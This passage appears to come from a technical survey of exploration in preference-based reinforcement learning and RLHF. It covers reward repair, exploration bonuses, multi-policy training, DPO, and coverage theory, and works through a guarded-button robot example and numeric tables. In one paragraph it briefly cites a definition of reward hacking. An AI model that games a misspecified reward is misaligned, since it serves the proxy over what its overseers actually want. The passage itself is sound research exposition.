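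The conditions are demanding. The judge must compare every trajectory that either policy could produce, make no mistakes, and compare by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available at that point. The repaired reward must reproduce all the judge's answers, and training must find the best policy for that reward. In the experiments, the judge compared a limited number of trajectories by total reward and sometimes made mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the assumption of an error-free judge by arguing that a policy exploiting a bad prior looks clearly different from a safe one. This is reasonable in early rounds, but less so once the two policies are similar in quality.

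Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee allows D to stay hidden. C is better than the reference policy, so an agent that does C forever satisfies the guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) calls a reward hackable if it correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behavior but optimizing it produces a worse policy. By that definition, the agent is not reward hacking either. Both the theorem and the definition are about avoiding harm, so missing a better behavior violates neither.

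A second version of PBRR can find D. It keeps a set of all the policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and looks for the two whose comparison would be most informative. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would be about as informative, it compares those. Otherwise it compares the most informative pair, even if the prior scores both policies low. Until D has been compared, the best policy might be one that does it, so policies that do D stay in the set until answers rule them out.

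For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved a bound on total regret over $T$ rounds, measured against the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. The proof assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

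No one knows how to compute the set of possibly best policies for large neural networks, so PBRR ran without this safeguard on the four benchmark tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the second version on three random problems, each with six situations, three actions and 729 possible policies. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$ in the second half, as predicted. But they had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theory allows, because with the wider margin the method could not have ruled out any policy in a practical number of rounds.

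### How much an underrated behavior costs

Missing an underrated behavior matters only if it was worth finding. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which reward errors slow down the training of a language model. They hold the reward fixed and use policy gradient, a family of methods that make responses with above-average reward more likely. In the simplest case, with one prompt and responses that share no features, training changes the model's internal score $\ell(y)$ for a response $y$ at the rate

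$$\frac{d\,\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward over all responses. A higher internal score makes the response more likely.

Under the formula, a response with a reward below $V$ becomes less likely anyway, so underrating it usually does no harm. The exception is the best response, because training moves away from it if the reward puts it below average.

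Good responses can also keep the model from learning better ones. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The internal score of the best response rises at a rate of 0.016, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast, because the model produces it much more often. Shang and colleagues proved that if the best response starts out rare enough, its probability falls until the model gives almost nothing but the mediocre response. The model can take arbitrarily long to leave that state, even though every reward is correct. If the reward instead underrates the mediocre response at −1, the model moves directly to the best one.

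This is another reason not to raise the reward for whichever of two poor behaviors was preferred. The three tomatoes near the sprinkler were worth visiting, but rewarding them more strongly made it harder for the agent to reach the other six.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it to write responses that met two constraints, where one constraint might be to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. But in some cases the half-point reward worked and the stricter one failed.

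They also proved that if two rewards disagree only about responses the starting model almost never gives, training on either produces nearly the same model. For this to hold, the responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. The result also only compares a wrong reward with the true one, and if the best response is very rare, training on the true reward would not find it in that time either. When judges' answers keep updating the reward, a response too rare to affect training also appears in few queries, so its score may still be wrong by the time the model could have learned to give it.

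Shang and colleagues used their analysis to build a better accuracy test for reward models. The test ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response scores below the model's average, because training would not favor that response anyway. It therefore also does not penalize a reward model that scores the best response even lower. The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement using a separate reward model as the ground truth. The new test usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

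## Which ways of exploring give people a wider range of robot behavior to compare?

A judge can raise the score of an underrated behavior only after seeing it, so the behavior must first enter the pool of clips from which the software draws queries. To widen that pool, researchers have let the agent explore before training begins, rewarded it for trying unfamiliar things, trained several agents at once, or taken candidates from a language model or a simulation. In most of these experiments, a program answers the queries and the agent has no hand-written reward. The results therefore show what widens the pool when no prior is narrowing it, but give less evidence about whether the same methods could overcome a strong prior.

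### Exploring before anyone judges

During PEBBLE's warm-up phase, which lasts 10,000 steps, the agent receives a reward for being in unusual situations:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s_t^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbor among all the states in the buffer. The reward is high where the agent has few earlier visits nearby, so the agent explores a wider range of states. This increases the entropy of the states it visits.

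Lee and colleagues tested the warm-up on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 answers. With the warm-up, the robot learned faster and performed better in the end. They also added it to their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, where it helped on two of three locomotion tasks. PEBBLE taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip from 50 human answers, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The warm-up explains only part of this improvement, because PEBBLE also reuses old experience more efficiently.

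In the button task, 10,000 steps amount to only 20 attempts. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE selected its queries from the latest 100 attempts, so these 20 eventually dropped out. The warm-up reward also doesn't depend on the task. A hand in an empty corner of the workspace gets the same reward as a hand above the guard if both are equally far from earlier situations. The warm-up therefore makes the first clips more varied, but it is unlikely to produce a motion that takes 50 well-chosen steps.

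### Rewarding the agent for uncertainty

Liang, Shu and colleagues extended the exploration into the main part of training in 2022, with a method called RUNE. It trains several reward models on the same answers and gives the agent

$$r=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the models' scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and the weight $\beta_t$ shrinks as training goes on. The agent earns extra reward where the models disagree, which is often where judges have compared little.

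Such a bonus can make a rare behavior much more common. At the guarded button, suppose holding the hand against the guard (A) scores 4, sliding along it (B) scores 3, and lifting the hand (C) scores 0. If the reward models agree about A and B but disagree about C, and this gives C a bonus of 3 points, C's share of attempts at temperature 0.5 rises from 0.03% to 11%.

The bonus for C can also be small, because models trained on the same comparisons of A and B may all predict a low reward for C. The program also computes the bonus only for steps the agent has taken, so the arm has to lift its hand by accident before the bonus can reinforce that movement.

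RUNE's results are mixed. Driss and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE on two navigation tasks, using four different numbers of answers for each task, and RUNE scored higher in only two of the eight cases. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured a final success rate of 60% for RUNE and 53% for PEBBLE on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World.

An agent that plans ahead can consider a behavior before it has tried it. *UBP2* describes a system that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and uses those predictions to simulate short sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward plus three bonuses, for uncertainty about the reward, about the environment's response, and about the long-term value of the situation where the sequence ends. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. A simulated lift of the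 hand can therefore receive a bonus even if the arm has never lifted its hand.

The system also uses uncertainty to choose queries, ranking pairs from the whole buffer and favoring those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten Meta-World tasks, it had an average success rate of 76.1% over a million training steps, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The next table shows the results with parts of the system removed.

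| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about long-term value | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment's response | 69.8% |
| Without the special choice of queries | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Removing the bonus for reward uncertainty, the kind of uncertainty that RUNE rewards, made almost no difference. Uncertainty about the environment's response mattered more, probably because an arm in these tasks first has to discover what happens when it touches and moves things, and because clips of such events give a judge something to compare. Most of these versions ran only five times per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

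The planner looks only a few steps ahead. Extending its horizon from 7 to 11 steps improved the results on three tasks, but the detour over the guard takes 50 steps. To continue with the detour, the planner would have to rely on its estimate of long-term value, which comes from a reward model trained without any preferences about the detour.

SENIOR, a system by Ni and colleagues, instead rewards the agent for moving its hand to places that are common in the preference data but that the agent rarely visits. It estimates how often each hand position occurs in the preference data and in the agent's experience, and gives a bonus proportional to the ratio of the first to the second. Built on PEBBLE, SENIOR reached a final success rate of 86% on the same six tasks. Built on Meta-Reward-Net, another preference-learning system, it reached 97%, compared with 54% for Meta-Reward-Net alone.

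This bonus does little to encourage a behavior that nobody has compared. If no clip in the preference data shows the hand above the guard, the numerator of the ratio is close to zero there, and so is the bonus. SENIOR gives people more clips from promising places they already know about, which can be very useful even if it reveals nothing new.

The system also changes which pairs people see. It discards clips in which the hand hardly moves, then favors pairs in which the hands move in different directions. At the guarded button, this would remove most of the pairs that show A against A and favor pairs that show a lift against a slide, if the buffer contained both. But it would also tend to leave out pairs that differ only in how gently the arm presses. The averages combine the effects of the bonus and the pair selection, so they don't show how much the extra exploration contributed.

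### Training several policies at once

In PB², Driss and colleagues train three policies together. The main policy maximizes the learned reward. The other two receive the same reward plus a bonus for being recognizable. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates which policy produced a given behavior, and the bonus is larger when it assigns a high probability to the correct policy. The simplest way for a policy to earn this bonus is to visit states the others don't. The judge then compares clips from different policies.

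Driss and colleagues tested PB² on two navigation tasks with very few answers. Higher scores in the table are better. Query-policy alignment is Hu and colleagues' method.

| Task | Answers | PB² | Query-policy alignment | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
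| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

With four answers on the open square, PB² did far better than query-policy alignment, but with ten answers it was slightly behind. Driss and colleagues conclude that exploration matters less once there is enough feedback. The pattern was nearly reversed in the maze, where PB² had the lowest score of all with eight answers and the largest lead with twenty. This may be because three policies need a certain number of answers before they differ in ways related to the task. The table has five runs per method and standard deviations that often exceed 50 points, so it isn't enough to settle the question.

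On locomotion tasks, PB² and query-policy alignment performed about equally well when the judge never made a mistake. PB² scored higher when the judge answered at random whenever two clips were close in quality. On one walking task, where this happened for differences below 10%, PB² scored about 750, query-policy alignment about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. So on these tasks variety mainly helped by making the clips easier to tell apart, not by leading the agents to better behavior that they would have missed even with a perfect judge.

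PB² limits how different the policies can become. A policy receives its bonus only while its average score under the reward model is at least about 90% of the main policy's score. After each round of answers, the other policies restart as copies of the main one, and no policy gets a bonus for the next 5,000 steps. These rules keep the policies from doing things that are new but useless, but they also exclude behavior that the reward model currently scores too low. With scores of 4 for A and 0 for C, a policy that switched from A to C would lose its bonus immediately. PB² therefore favors different behaviors that score about equally well under the current reward model. It would find the lift over the guard only if the reward model did not yet score that behavior much lower than the alternatives.

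### The case for staying close to the current policy

Hu and colleagues ask only about recent behavior. They explain why with the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer answers questions about not harming people. The advice is sound, but it doesn't teach the robot how to grip a block.

They support the argument with a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the average error of the learned reward over the situations and actions that occur under the current policy, and let $\epsilon_Q$ be the average error the agent makes when it calculates values from that reward. The average error of the estimated values is then at most

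$$\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\epsilon_Q$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, each unit of average reward error can add as much as 100 units of error to the values. Errors in places the policy never visits don't affect the bound, so a designer who can collect only a few answers should collect them about places the policy does visit.

The bound applies to evaluating the current policy, though, not to finding a better one. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C 3 points too low. If C makes up 0.03% of attempts, its error raises the average error by only about 0.001 points. The agent's reward estimates can therefore be almost perfect on average while it still misses the best behavior.

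Experiments on locomotion support the argument well. When Hu and colleagues added only one part of their method to PEBBLE, the restriction to recent behavior, performance on three tasks improved considerably. With the full method and 100 answers, a simulated two-legged walker scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. With 60 answers, the full method scored 672 and PEBBLE scored 205.

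The advantage was much smaller on the manipulation tasks.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | Query-policy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% |

The standard deviation was about 40 percentage points in most of these cases, so none of the three differences means much. Query-policy alignment and PEBBLE both averaged 53% on Ni and colleagues' six manipulation tasks, which include two of the same tasks. Query-policy alignment did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%).

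A walking robot can improve its gait little by little, so it usually needs feedback on clips of its current gait. An arm that has never touched the drawer has less to gain from more detailed feedback on its current movements. Hu and colleagues' settings fit this explanation. They drew queries from the last 10 attempts for most tasks, the last 30 for the drawer and for unlocking the door, and the last 60 for opening the door.

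A larger pool of attempts is more likely to include a rare behavior. At temperature 1, the chance that the pool has no example of C falls from 88% with 10 attempts to 67% with 30, 45% with 60 and 26% with PEBBLE's 100. Hu and colleagues also found that shrinking the pool to five attempts did not always help. They suggest that clips from so few attempts tend to look alike and give the reward model less information.

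They also consider exploration by the agent useful, and their method did worse when they removed the learning algorithm's bonus for acting unpredictably. They object only to asking people about old behavior. Much of the disagreement with Driss and colleagues disappears once we separate how the agent explores from which behavior people are asked about. PB² also asks people about current behavior, but it has three current policies instead of one.

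Two later methods try to combine both kinds of queries. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a reward model is reliable only for behavior like that in its preference data, and that errors just outside this range do the most damage because the policy moves there next. The method sends the agent to places near the current policy that the data covers poorly, then mixes queries about familiar and unfamiliar behavior. Coverage grows gradually, so the method should help most when a series of small improvements leads to the best behavior. The detour over the guard is a hard case because its first half looks like a loss of progress.

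UBP2 searches the whole buffer for queries, which Hu and colleagues advise against. Unlike PEBBLE's, its search looks for high predicted reward as well as uncertainty. Replacing it with an ordinary search lowered the average success rate from 76.1% to 69.3%. Old behavior therefore seems worth asking people about if it looks promising, even when the current policy no longer produces it.

### Taking candidates from a language model or a simulation

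All these methods rely on the agent's trial and error to produce new behavior, but a designer can also get candidates from elsewhere. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) used GPT-4 to propose ways for a four-legged robot to express emotions. They first trained a single policy that can follow many rewards, each selected by five numbers: the robot's speed, the tilt of its body, and one number for each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding).

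When a user asks for a behavior such as "happy", GPT-4 proposes several new settings based on a few examples of settings with descriptions. The robot acts out each one, and the user ranks the results. A ranking of four behaviors contains six pairwise comparisons, and the program gets many more training examples by cutting the behaviors into short clips. It then adjusts the setting's five numbers until they fit the ranking. The robot can use the new setting immediately because the policy needs no further training.

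Clark and colleagues compared this combined method with ranking randomly chosen settings and with using GPT-4's answer directly. An expert had defined the right setting for each of five emotions, and a program did the ranking. The mean squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for random candidates and 0.821 for GPT-4 alone. In a separate

study, 11 people preferred the combined method's behavior to the alternatives 76% of the time. Five other people described their own emotions, ranked the candidates themselves and preferred the combined method's results 77% of the time.

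Random settings cover the range of possible behaviors more evenly than GPT-4's proposals do, but they led to about twice the error. When people can rank only a handful of behaviors, an even spread uses most of those rankings on behaviors unrelated to the request.

However, GPT-4 then biases which behaviors get explored. For "happy", it proposed trots and bounds at different speeds and tilts, so someone who thinks a pacing robot looks happiest would have no clip of pacing to rank. The five numbers also limit what anyone can ask for, and Clark and colleagues expect adding more to make the method less efficient.

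A simulation can show people behavior that no robot has carried out. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues train a model on recorded data to predict how the environment responds. They use it to construct hypothetical trajectories that are meant to have a high predicted reward, have a low one, be novel, or make several reward models disagree. A user then labels the behavior with rewards instead of comparing pairs. An agent can therefore learn about car crashes without crashing a car. They tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a racing game.

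For the guarded button, such a method could construct a clip of the hand going over the guard even if the arm had always stayed in front of it. But the clip's accuracy would depend on the prediction model. If all the recorded data comes from an arm that followed the distance prior, the model has to extrapolate to what happens above the guard, and people might judge a motion that the real arm can't make.

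### Letting people search the pool

A judge who sees one pair at a time may never see a rare behavior, even if it is in the pool. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that shows the whole pool at once. It groups up to about 200 behaviors by similarity and displays the groups as segments of a circular chart. The user can open any segment, watch the clips, assemble two groups and choose the better one. Lines on the chart mark earlier comparisons and suggested new ones where the reward models' predictions differ.

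Comparing a group of $m$ behaviors with a group of $n$ produces $\max(m,n)$ training pairs, so that each behavior appears at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using all $m\times n$ pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima.

The interface helps people find behaviors already in the pool but doesn't add new ones. At temperature 1, 200 attempts at the guarded button have a 93% chance of including C at least once, and someone browsing the chart could pick it out and compare it several times. At temperature 0.5, the chance is only 6%, so the attempts usually wouldn't include C.

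In simulations of six tasks, the interactive method increased the final return by 69.34% on average compared with ordinary pairs. But the simulated user chose groups by their true returns and spread the comparisons evenly from the worst behavior to the best, whereas a real user has to judge quality by eye. The interactive method also used more preferences, 690 on average compared with 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of preferences, the interactive method still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

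In another test, an algorithm chose the groups without any browsing. With equal numbers of preferences, this did worse than ordinary pairs, so comparing groups is not enough by itself to improve the reward model. The improvement depends on which groups are chosen, and the simulated user had ideal information for choosing them.

Ten reinforcement learning experts then used both interfaces to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move forward, judging for 21 minutes with each. They gave 87% more preferences with the new interface, and 10.8% of their answers were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The average return was 61% higher with the new interface (1,043 versus 648), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. The experts found the new interface more useful but harder to work with.

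Kompatscher and colleagues use a walking robot to explain why the choice of comparisons matters. Early in training, the most obvious comparisons show that standing is better than lying on the ground. A robot trained only on these comparisons will stand still to avoid falling. People also need to compare crawling forward with lying still, so that the reward model learns that moving forward is good even when done badly.

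### What kind of variety helps

More variety does not help on every task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried bonuses for entropy and for uncertainty on their tasks with misleading priors, but in most of the environments these methods still did worse than PBRR. They explain that most states in these tasks are bad. An insulin controller that looks for unfamiliar situations will probably find many ways to harm the patient, and people would spend their time ranking them. PBRR instead compares behavior against a reference policy that already avoids the worst behavior.

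On Meta-World, by contrast, UBP2's bonuses raised the average success rate. An unusual arm movement there wastes a little time at worst, and it may bring the arm into contact with the object for the first time. Undirected exploration is therefore more useful when more of the unexplored behavior is worth judging.

Variety seems most useful when a judge can easily tell the behaviors apart and each has some chance of being good. This would explain why GPT-4's proposals led to better results than random settings, and why PB² gives no bonus to policies that fall far behind.

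But in most of these systems, the current reward model determines which behaviors have a chance of being good. If it starts from a misleading prior, it will rule out the same behaviors that the prior does. With PB²'s 90% rule and a distance prior, an arm would be unlikely to lift its hand over the guard, however many policies the designer trained. To find such a behavior, the designer needs a source of candidates that does not depend on the prior's scores, such as a person who demonstrates the detour once or a policy trained for another purpose. A bonus for uncertainty about the environment could also work, if it is large enough to outweigh the 10 points that the detour loses.

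## What plays the part of the hand-written reward in language model training?

Before preference training, developers train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote, so it starts with far more skill than an untrained robot arm. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes the usual next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF works much as it does for robots, with written responses in place of video clips.

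In language model training, the fine-tuned model plays the part of the hand-written reward. It already produces text that a judge can rank, so nobody has to write a distance formula. It also makes some answers much more likely than others before anyone has compared them, so, like the hand-written reward, it is an exploration prior that biases which answers the judge sees.

### The reference model as a prior reward

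RLHF keeps the fine-tuned model as a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalizes departures from it. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for the response $y$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses. Writing it out and regrouping the terms gives

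$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y)]$ is the entropy of the responses. The robot arm's learning algorithm has the same objective, a reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with $\beta$ as the temperature. The term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sits where the prior reward $r_0$ sat, and $r$ sits where the residual sat. The best policy has the same form as well:

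$$\pi^*(y)\propto e^{(r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question in way A 72% of the time, B 27% and C 1.3%. At $\beta=1$, the values of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are as far apart as the prior scores of 4, 3 and 0 at the guarded button. Let the judge's true values for A, B and C again be 0, 1 and 3. The table gives the share of C after training, first with a reward model that has learned all three values, then with one that scores C the same as A because nobody compared C with the other answers.

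| $\beta$ | Share of C, correct reward model | Share of C, reward model that scores C like A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.0002% |

A hand-written prior has a fixed size, so lowering the temperature makes it more decisive. In language model training, $\beta$ is the temperature but also multiplies the prior, so lowering it makes the reward model more decisive instead. C then becomes more common if the reward model is right about it and nearly disappears if not. Before any comparisons, the reward model scores everything equally, so $\beta$ has no effect and the language model answers as the reference model does, with C in 1.3% of its responses.

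The parallel is inexact because Cao and colleagues put the sum of prior and residual into the Bradley-Terry formula, so their residual learns to correct the prior's mistakes. RLHF instead fits $r$ alone to the comparisons and adds $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ afterwards. A high reward can outweigh that term, but the comparisons never correct it. At $\beta=1$, even a perfect reward model raises C only to 16%, compared with 84% for a policy that follows the judge's values alone.

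The two priors also differ greatly in quality. The distance formula gives the same score to an arm going over the guard and an arm waving off to the side. A reference model has learned from a great deal of text and assigns a probability to every possible response, down to the choice of words. It is also usually competent. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) started from a model that already solved 73% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In this respect a reference model is more like the prior that Cao and colleagues learned from demonstrations than like the distance formula. It may share that prior's weakness of keeping the policy close to what the demonstrators did, because $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is low for a rare response whether it is rare because it is bad or because few people could have written it.

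### Rules, tests and rubrics

Designers also write rewards for language models by hand. A length rule subtracts points for every word over a limit, and a format rule gives a point when the answer appears in the required place. For math and programming, software can check the final answer or run the code. A rubric lists criteria, and another language model usually awards the points.

By the formula for $\pi^*$, a rule worth $w$ points changes the odds of a response by a factor of $e^{w/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.02$, a penalty of 0.1 divides the odds by 148. A kind of answer that made up 10% of responses would drop to 0.07%, so judges would rarely see it. That is fine for answers in a broken format, but a length rule also removes long explanations that some readers would have preferred. If the rule is in force while people are still comparing responses, they get little chance to express that preference.

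The exact rule can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, partial credit could leave a model meeting only the easier of two constraints. That result concerns which constraints the model learned to meet, not how varied its answers were, so it is only indirect evidence that rules narrow sampling. Partial credit of this kind is common. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs by preferring whichever of two programs passed more test cases, with ties going to the one with fewer errors. Under this rule, a program that takes a better approach but fails most tests because of one slip loses to any program that passes more.

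An all-or-nothing check has the opposite problem. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) used a program to verify math answers and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts contain no correct answer and so yield no pair to learn from. Pairs are missing because the reference model rarely answers correctly, even though the rule is perfectly accurate here.

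Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, propose a way to use rough rewards that limits the damage they do. For summaries, the rough reward can be an existing metric such as ROUGE, which scores the overlap with an expert's summary. ROUGE is very easy to compute, but it underrates a good summary that uses different words. Huang and colleagues train policies on several such rewards and use those policies to generate responses while a new policy is learning. They choose among the policies by how often each one wins against the new policy. A bad reward should therefore lose its influence quickly, unlike a fixed prior, which stays in the sum permanently. In their theoretical version, early losses shrink as long as at least one of the rewards is good.

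### When the better answer never comes up

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. It rests on the formula for $\pi^*$, which we can solve for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Any policy thus implies a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other, the gap in implied reward is $0.1\times\ln 4=0.14$, and the predicted chance that the preferred response is chosen rises from 50% to 53%.

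Offline DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the current model writes two responses, a judge picks one, the model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats. New responses come only from the randomness of the model's sampling, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. They proved that passive exploration can fail for a very long time.

Their example has a single prompt and two possible answers, $a$ with a reward of 1 and $b$ with a reward of ½. The reference model gives $a$ with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The only available policies are the reference model and the optimal policy.

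1. Online DPO starts as the reference model and draws two answers. The chance that both are $b$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is nearly 1.
2. A comparison of $b$ with $b$ has an implied reward gap of zero under any policy. The loss is $\log 2$ for both policies, so the comparison gives no reason to switch.
3. The model stays as it is, and the next round begins in the same way.

After $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, the chance that $a$ has never appeared is still about 37%. In that case, every policy so far is at least 1/8 short of the optimal value, where value includes the penalty.

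| $\beta$ | How often the reference model gives the better answer | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |

The waiting time in this table depends on $\varepsilon$ alone. It is longer for small $\beta$ only because Xie and colleagues chose a different reference model for each $\beta$. $\beta$ determines how rare an answer can be and still be worth finding. Moving from the reference model to a policy that always answers $a$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is exactly 1/8 in every row, and raises the reward by nearly ½. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy may therefore consist of answers that the reference model almost never gives.

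With rewards on this scale, the proposition covers values of $\beta$ up to about 0.087. Li and Yan note that values of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. But only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, and a real reward model's rewards do not run from ½ to 1, so the table cannot be used to predict how long the wait would have been for InstructGPT.

The proof also assumes that a tie leaves the reference model in place. This is reasonable because two identical responses produce no gradient, so ordinary training would not move the model either. Real training can also do better than the example because what a model learns from one prompt can help it with the next. But a model rarely gets 134,000 attempts at the same prompt.

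### How much must the reference model cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, studied what a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons when the responses all come from the reference model. They distinguish two kinds of coverage. Global coverage with a constant $C$ means that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times the probability it has under the reference model. A policy could give the same response every time, so if the reference model gives that response once in a million times, $C$ must be at least a million. Partial coverage applies this limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

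Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas partial coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO's loss involves only the compared responses, so it doesn't stop the model from giving high probability to a response that nobody compared. RLHF generates fresh responses during training and computes the KL penalty on those, so it penalizes this kind of drift. Song and colleagues therefore call RLHF "online", although, unlike online DPO, it collects no new preference judgments. They also combined DPO with a penalty on fresh responses, and this beat plain DPO on a summarization task and on general chat benchmarks.

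This advantage protects against overrated responses, but it doesn't make a judge more likely to see a rare good response. Partial coverage can also be poor. Song and colleagues point out that even a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference model can give some responses exponentially more probability than the reference model does.

Huang and colleagues arrive at a more hopeful result. They measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the optimal policy by the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ over the optimal policy's responses, which equals 1 if the two are identical. They proved that

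$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*|\pi)\le 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\kappa(x)$ grows roughly in proportion to $x$. A policy with a high value must therefore cover the optimal policy well. On this view, a developer who collects comparisons with the best policy available is also exploring in the right places, and the usual conflict between doing well and trying new things goes away.

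The result assumes that the optimal policy is among the candidates and that no candidate's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. How tight the bound is depends almost entirely on $\beta$. For a maximum reward of 1 and a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimal value, coverage is at most 1.9 at $\beta=1$, which is excellent, but the bound rises to about 485 million at $\beta=0.1$.

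So the bound does not contradict the example with two answers. At $\beta=0.02$, the reference model in that example has poor coverage, about 518, and a poor value, about 0.37 below the optimum. Huang and colleagues stress that the connection between coverage and value comes from the penalty. Without a penalty, a policy that never gives the best answer can come as close as we like to the optimal value by always giving the second-best one. With a very small $\beta$, training is nearly in that situation. The value in the formula is also the value to the judge, which a developer has to estimate from responses that the policies produce.

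Two other theoretical results seem to show that passive exploration is enough, but the first does not rule out very long waits. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can follow its current reward estimate with no exploration bonus and still have total regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$, so it easily allows a wait of 134,000 rounds, or of a billion.

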